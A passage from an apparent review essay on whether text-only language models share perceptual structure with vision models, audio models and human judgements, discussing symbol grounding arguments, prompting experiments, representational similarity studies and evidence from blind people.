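| Correlation of ratings | 0.04–0.47 | 0.84 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.99 |
| RSA | 0.00–0.10 | 0.38 | 0.81–0.86 | 0.91 |

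People's judgements of the words depended most on spectral tilt, which is how quickly a sound's energy falls off towards high frequencies. The human similarity table had a correlation of 0.43 with a table based on spectral tilt. The models' correlation with that table was never above 0.06, and no other acoustic property came close to making up the difference.

Gemini 3.5 Flash matched "bouba" and "kiki" to the expected shapes every time, more reliably than people do. Its ratings of the unfamiliar words correlated with people's at only 0.39, so Tsai and colleagues suspect that it recognised the two famous examples from text. Any test that relies on well-known stimuli could have the same problem.

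They conclude that the weakness lies in how the models represent speech. Their evidence does not quite establish this, because they compared the acoustic measurements with the models' answers, not with their vectors for the sounds. A model might encode spectral tilt without linking it to the word "round". The two tasks also differ, because roundness is visible in a picture of a shape but only associated with a sound. Still, people agree well about the sounds too, so the sound task does have answers, and the models mostly fail to find them.

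### Are models closer to people also closer to language models?

This is an open question. None of these studies compared the same vision or audio models with both people and separately trained language models. The existing evidence is mixed.

Some evidence supports a link between matching human perception and matching other models. Muttenthaler and colleagues reported in 2024 that the extra training on human-like judgements made vision models more similar to one another. It also moved pictures of lizards closer to pictures of other animals, and a language model would presumably group their captions the same way. Among audio models, CLAP is near the top and PANN at the bottom, both in matching human judgements of timbre and in the earlier comparisons with text. But CLAP learned from captions, which alone could explain its closeness to language models. MFCCs also match listeners better than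 PANN does, even though they are computed without using any knowledge of what made the sound.

Vision offers a possible counterexample. DINOv2 did far better than a transformer trained to classify pictures when Maniparambil and colleagues matched pictures to captions, but far worse than a transformer classifier on THINGS. The two classifiers were probably not the same model, and the broad comparisons would have put DINOv2 ahead, so the reversal may reflect the choice of human test more than any general rule.

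Two models can also be about equally close to people and still differ from each other. Given 48 worked examples, the language model in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* predicted people's THINGS choices nearly as well as the best unfitted vision model. It was weakest on colour, whereas vision models tend to give appearance too much weight.

A direct test would be fairly simple, because the 2024 study released its retrained vision models. Researchers could measure each model's mutual kNN with a language model before and after the extra training. However, people's choices among nameable objects reflect categories that are also present in language, so a rise might show that the training brought vision models closer to language without making them any better at capturing how things look. Repeating the test with judgements of colour patches or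 unfamiliar textures would help to separate these two effects.

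## Is the shared structure evidence of perceptual grounding?

Language models trained only on text partly agree with vision models, audio models and people's judgements of colours and tones. Whether this makes them perceptually grounded depends on what grounding requires. Some researchers think it requires a sensory link between a word and the thing it refers to, while others think a concept only needs the right relations to other concepts.

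### A link to things, or the right relations

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which is how words get their meaning when their definitions consist of more words that also need defining. Someone who knows no Chinese couldn't learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary alone. The problem concerns words that refer to something, such as "cat", and not words such as "if". *Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025) distinguishes direct grounding, which comes from sensing and acting on things, from indirect grounding, which comes from verbal descriptions and depends on direct grounding. ChatGPT has no direct grounding, and Harnad concludes that it does not understand what it writes.

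Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts replying in place of one of the people. It can manage small talk, but when the other person describes a new coconut catapult, it can only send vague praise, and when she needs a weapon against a bear, it cannot help.

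Current language models would probably give sensible advice about the bear, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. That weakens the prediction that a text-only system must eventually be exposed, but it doesn't affect the argument's separate point that the octopus has never observed a coconut and could not pick one out from a row of objects.

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, replies that these arguments combine two requirements, an intention to communicate and a connection to the world, and that neither is settled. Under conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning comes mostly or entirely from its relations to other words and the inferences it takes part in. For example, the phrase "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" is meaningful, although nobody has met the baby. On this view, whether a language model has meanings depends on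 how its internal concepts relate to one another.

Pavlick also answers those who insist on a link to the world. Most of her readers have never met her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, but they can refer to her because they learned the name from someone who had. A language model that learns "red" from people who have seen red would be part of a similar causal chain. The weak point in this comparison is that her readers have met other grandmothers, whereas a text-only model has never perceived anything. Harnad could accept that people can pass on reference through words and still insist that some of the learner's own words need direct grounding.

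### What a similarity score can show

Similarity scores bear directly only on relational grounding. Suppose a model places red, yellow, green and blue at equal distances around a circle, in that order. Swapping yellow and blue would leave the distance between every pair of colours unchanged, so the similarity table would be identical. We therefore could not tell from the table alone which word goes with which colour.

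In the usual tests, the known pairs of pictures and captions supply that link. A high score then means that the relations match after someone else has connected the words to the things. The matching experiments by Schnaus and colleagues come closest to an exception, because they used no known pairs. Real colours are also less symmetrical than those in the example. Yellow is usually lighter than blue, so a detailed enough table might rule out the swap.

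However, a model that has the right relations among its words could need only a few examples to link them directly to what they describe. Pavlick compares this to someone lost in the woods who learns which way is north and east and can then work out south and west. In an experiment with Roma Patel, she gave language models a few examples connecting words for colours or directions to representations of those colours or directions. After seeing examples of the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red, the largest models could find the right word for distant colours such as navy. They did significantly better than chance overall, but were far from perfect. An octopus with equally good relations among its words might need only a few labelled objects to recognise a coconut.

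In the theories Landau and Keren favour, what an internal state represents depends on its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it for. Neither similarity nor a causal history is enough by itself to establish this function. Older versions of these theories derived function from evolution, which would exclude language models, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea also allows functions to come from learning and feedback. Landau and Keren therefore want researchers to trace which parts of a model use a representation and how that use contributes to success or failure at a task.

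Shared structure may not be enough to establish perceptual grounding. Next-word prediction trains a model to predict what people write about dogs, not to detect dogs. The model's internal state for "dog" might therefore have the function of tracking text about dogs, even if its relations to the model's other states match those in a vision model.

### Is word use only surface statistics?

Ramidi and Scharp doubt that knowledge of the world is as separate from "surface statistics", the patterns in which words occur together, as the debate often suggests. They quote the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who observes that someone describing a hiking trip will probably use words like "mountain", "trail" and "camping", because those things occur together in experience. Patterns among things cause patterns among words because people perceive the things and write about them.

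For example, Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Kumar and colleagues of thousands of odorants and the words people use for their smells, such as "citrus" and "woody". Chemically similar molecules tended to have similar descriptions. A classifier given only the chemical properties could predict the kind of description with scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anyone who learned only which smell words go together would therefore learn something about the molecules.

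A match that comes from word statistics may still reflect perception, since the statistics may be how perceptual structure reaches the model. But they are a selective record, because people mention what is useful or surprising and leave out much of what everyone can see.

Ramidi and Scharp suggest that grounding may require only the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way. This would make grounding very easy to achieve. A printed table of word counts has patterns that come from the world through human writers, but few people would say that the words are grounded for the table. The causal account is better at explaining why text contains perceptual structure than why a system that learns this structure should count as grounded.

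### Asking a language model to see or hear

Wang and colleagues tested whether a prompt could make a text-only model's representations more similar to those of vision or audio models. They again had Qwen3 continue each caption, usually for 128 tokens, and averaged its internal vectors over the continuation and all layers. The vector for a caption therefore also reflects what the model has written about it.

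Even without a sensory cue, these vectors aligned better with vision and audio models than vectors from the caption alone did. The researchers then asked Qwen3-32B to imagine either seeing or hearing what the caption described. The "see" prompt raised alignment with the vision model DINOv2 on the Wikipedia pictures and lowered alignment with the audio model BEATs on AudioCaps. The "hear" prompt had the opposite effects.

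Without generation, when the researchers averaged vectors over the original input only, adding "see" or "hear" lowered alignment compared with no cue. The wording also mattered, as an instruction to imagine seeing the scene worked much better than the phrase "they imagined seeing". The gain therefore came from following an instruction and not just from the presence of a sensory word.

One caption shows how the continuation changes the vector. It described a beetle whose smell had reportedly once driven a village to evacuate. Without a cue, Qwen3 largely repeated the caption's facts, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a buttercup and an abbey. Asked to imagine seeing the beetle, Qwen3 wrote about a small, dark insect with a hard exoskeleton, and most of the neighbours became insects or spiders. The method failed on "MOLA map of Suess", a map of Mars, because Qwen3 generated speculation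 about Narnia and Dr. Seuss. The caption's neighbours then had less in common with the picture's.

To find out which words were responsible, Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the continuations without sensory language. Alignment fell significantly for both vision and audio. They say the rewriting preserves the content, but in their baseball example it also replaced the batter and the catcher with a "person" and an "individual". Some of the fall may therefore come from losing the names of things, not just details of how they looked or sounded.

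A second control used ten visual attributes drawn at random from a list of 45,092. Adding them to a caption lowered alignment with vision, and replacing the caption with them lowered it further. So visual details help only if they suit the scene.

### Hidden structure or a better caption?

Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model's representation of a text does not specify what kind of evidence the text is based on, and that the prompt shifts it toward visual or auditory evidence. This would reveal perceptual structure that does not appear in a single pass over the caption. A simpler explanation is that the prompt makes the model write a more informative caption. Longer and more detailed captions had already raised alignment in tests by Huh and colleagues and by Koepke and colleagues, which did not prompt models to imagine anything.

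Several results favour the simpler explanation. The prompts improved alignment only when the model generated text, and "describe" could produce higher alignment than "imagine". With continuations of 256 tokens, either sensory prompt improved alignment with both the vision model and the audio model, compared with no cue. If "see" and "hear" selected different hidden representations, it would be odd for a prompt about sound to bring the language model closer to the vision model. A fuller description of the scene could easily improve alignment with both. At 512 tokens, alignment could fall again, apparently because the text drifted off the subject.

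The sensory prompts changed vectors throughout the network, not only in the final layer that selects the next word. This rules out a very superficial effect on word choice, but any change in the text would also change the middle layers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the finished continuation, without the prompt, to a different language model and averaging its vectors in a single pass. If alignment rose just as much, the improvement would come from the text.

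The better-caption explanation still requires the model to have information about appearance. The beetle caption did not mention the beetle's colour or hard shell, but Qwen3 could supply both from what it had learned from text. This is evidence that text contains facts about how things look and that a model can use them to make its similarities more like those of vision. It does not show that the model has perceptual structure beyond what it can put into words.

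The "see" prompt also slightly improved Qwen3-14B's accuracy on questions about pictures. A vision-language model wrote a caption for each picture, and Qwen3-14B answered yes-or-no questions from the caption alone. With the prompt, accuracy on 2,334 questions rose from 64.78% to 67.14%, or by about 55 correct answers. The prompt did not improve performance on numerical calculation or translation, where picturing the scene should not help.

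However, the two prompts differed in more than the cue. One told the model to answer "by using" the caption, and the other told it to answer by imagining what it looks like. In the published example, which concerns a winter scene with skaters, the question is whether the artwork exists as a painting. Without the cue, Qwen3 answered no because the caption didn't mention a painting. With it, Qwen3 referred to a painting by Hendrick Avercamp and answered yes. The prompt with the cue apparently let it use facts about art that weren't in the caption. Accuracy improved most on film posters, from 70.07% to 78.91%, which accounts for almost half of the additional correct answers. Those questions are about details such as a film's title or director, so recalling facts about films would help more than imagining the poster.

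### Agreement without shared reasoning

Even when relations match strongly, models may not use what they share. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured CKA between the vectors of 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in science, common sense, maths and common misconceptions. They compared problems that most models solved with problems that most failed.

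Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. If models became alike because they represented the world correctly, we would expect their representations to be more similar on the problems they solve. The pattern varied between benchmarks, though.

| Benchmark | What it tests | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|---|
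| ARC-Challenge | Science | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | +0.007 |
| GSM8K | School-level maths | −0.122 |

The difference is clear on two benchmarks, negligible on one and reversed on the fourth. Usama and Chang suggest that maths differs because few methods give the right answer, so successful models have to work in similar ways, but say this needs testing. The four differences average 0.02, compared with 0.067 when the problems are pooled. The pooled figure may therefore partly reflect which benchmarks supplied the hard and easy problems. The results still show that two models can agree closely about a problem that both get wrong.

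Untrained networks were even more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. They also shared more nearest neighbours. Usama and Chang attribute much of the agreement between language models to their common architecture. Giving every model the same questions probably also contributed, because even a network with random weights can give similar vectors to two questions that share many words.

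This untrained baseline is a good reason to distrust raw scores between language models, but it does not account for the agreement between vision and language. The study compares only language models. A picture and its caption have no words or pixels in common, which is presumably why the untrained text encoder that Balestriero and LeCun tested matched an image model only at chance level.

Usama and Chang also tested for the kind of causal role that Landau and Keren ask for. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's vectors whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models, where it was right 66% of the time. When they removed the information the classifier relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a later test on problems that most models had solved. They conclude that models share information about correctness without using it much.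 But always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the classifier had found little shared information to remove. An answer's correctness is also very different from how something looks or sounds.

### What blind people know about the visual world

People blind from birth are a better comparison for learning about appearance through language. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults judge the similarity in meaning between visual words, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse", almost identically. Blind people also do not seem to treat such words as merely abstract, since their brains respond differently to "rainbow" than to "freedom". However, their responses to "rainbow" also differ from those to "rain", which they can feel and hear.

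Blind people's knowledge of particular objects is less complete. In a study by Kim and colleagues, described in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they did not use colour when grouping them.

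As in the fruit result, language models' representations seem to give colour too little weight. In both cases, language seems to convey a fact about colour but not how much colour matters to sighted people.

Blind people learn from more than text. They also hear, move about and talk with others who are looking at the same objects. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls size and shape "remappable" because people can learn them through other senses, such as touch. Colour is harder to learn that way, and it is where blind people's knowledge differs noticeably from sighted people's. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* reports that blind people are more sensitive than sighted people to statistics derived from text, which suggests that they rely more on language where vision is missing. The evidence shows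 that someone can learn a lot from language about a sense they lack, but not that language would be enough for a learner with no senses at all.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers have used simple word vectors to control for word co-occurrence. These vectors did nearly as well as some language models on colours and sounds, but less well in the transfer to Qwen3-VL. Such controls show how much a model needs to learn from text to reproduce perceptual structure, but they cannot rule out that the structure is perceptual, because word co-occurrence counts may also contain it.

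A more revealing control would use descriptions from people who never perceived the stimulus. No one seems to have published such a comparison with vision or audio models. The closest data come from *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, in which blind and sighted people listed the features of animals and objects. The two groups had much knowledge in common, but blind people listed fewer perceptual features for animals. Researchers could give both sets of lists to a language model and compare its representations of the animals with DINOv2's. They would have to match the lists for length.

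If the blind participants' lists aligned equally well with vision, a writer could pass on an animal's visual structure without having seen the animal. That would fit the idea of a causal chain, because blind people learn many of these facts from sighted people. If alignment fell mainly for properties such as colour, that would show which parts of the structure depend on the writer's own perception.

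Asking models about perceptual facts that people seldom write down would test whether they infer more than their training data states. Many texts say that elephants are huge, but few compare the sizes of a bear and a cow. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested language models and vision-language models on sensory contrasts. Accuracy was mostly between 50% and 70%. The best model overall was BERT, which was trained only on text and scored 72.21%. Models also trained on images did no better than their text-only counterparts, and some did worse.

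This may mean that vision adds nothing, that the test does not measure what vision provides, or that the models do not use visual information when answering in text. A test of unwritten facts should be one that a model with suitable visual training can pass. Otherwise, we learn little from a text-only model's failure about what it lacks. The unfamiliar spoken words used by Tsai and colleagues had a similar problem, since even models that process sound did badly on them.

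Interventions can test whether a feature has the same function in two models, which is closer to what Landau and Keren ask for. Murphy and Brostow got the clearest positive result by transferring object names into Qwen3-VL, but the effect was much weaker in classifiers that had never received text. A stricter test would take the difference between a text-only model's representations of high and low pitch and add it to the activations of an audio model trained without labels or captions. If the audio model then treated a tone as higher in pitch but unchanged in loudness and timbre, the two models would share a perceptual feature that works the same way in both.
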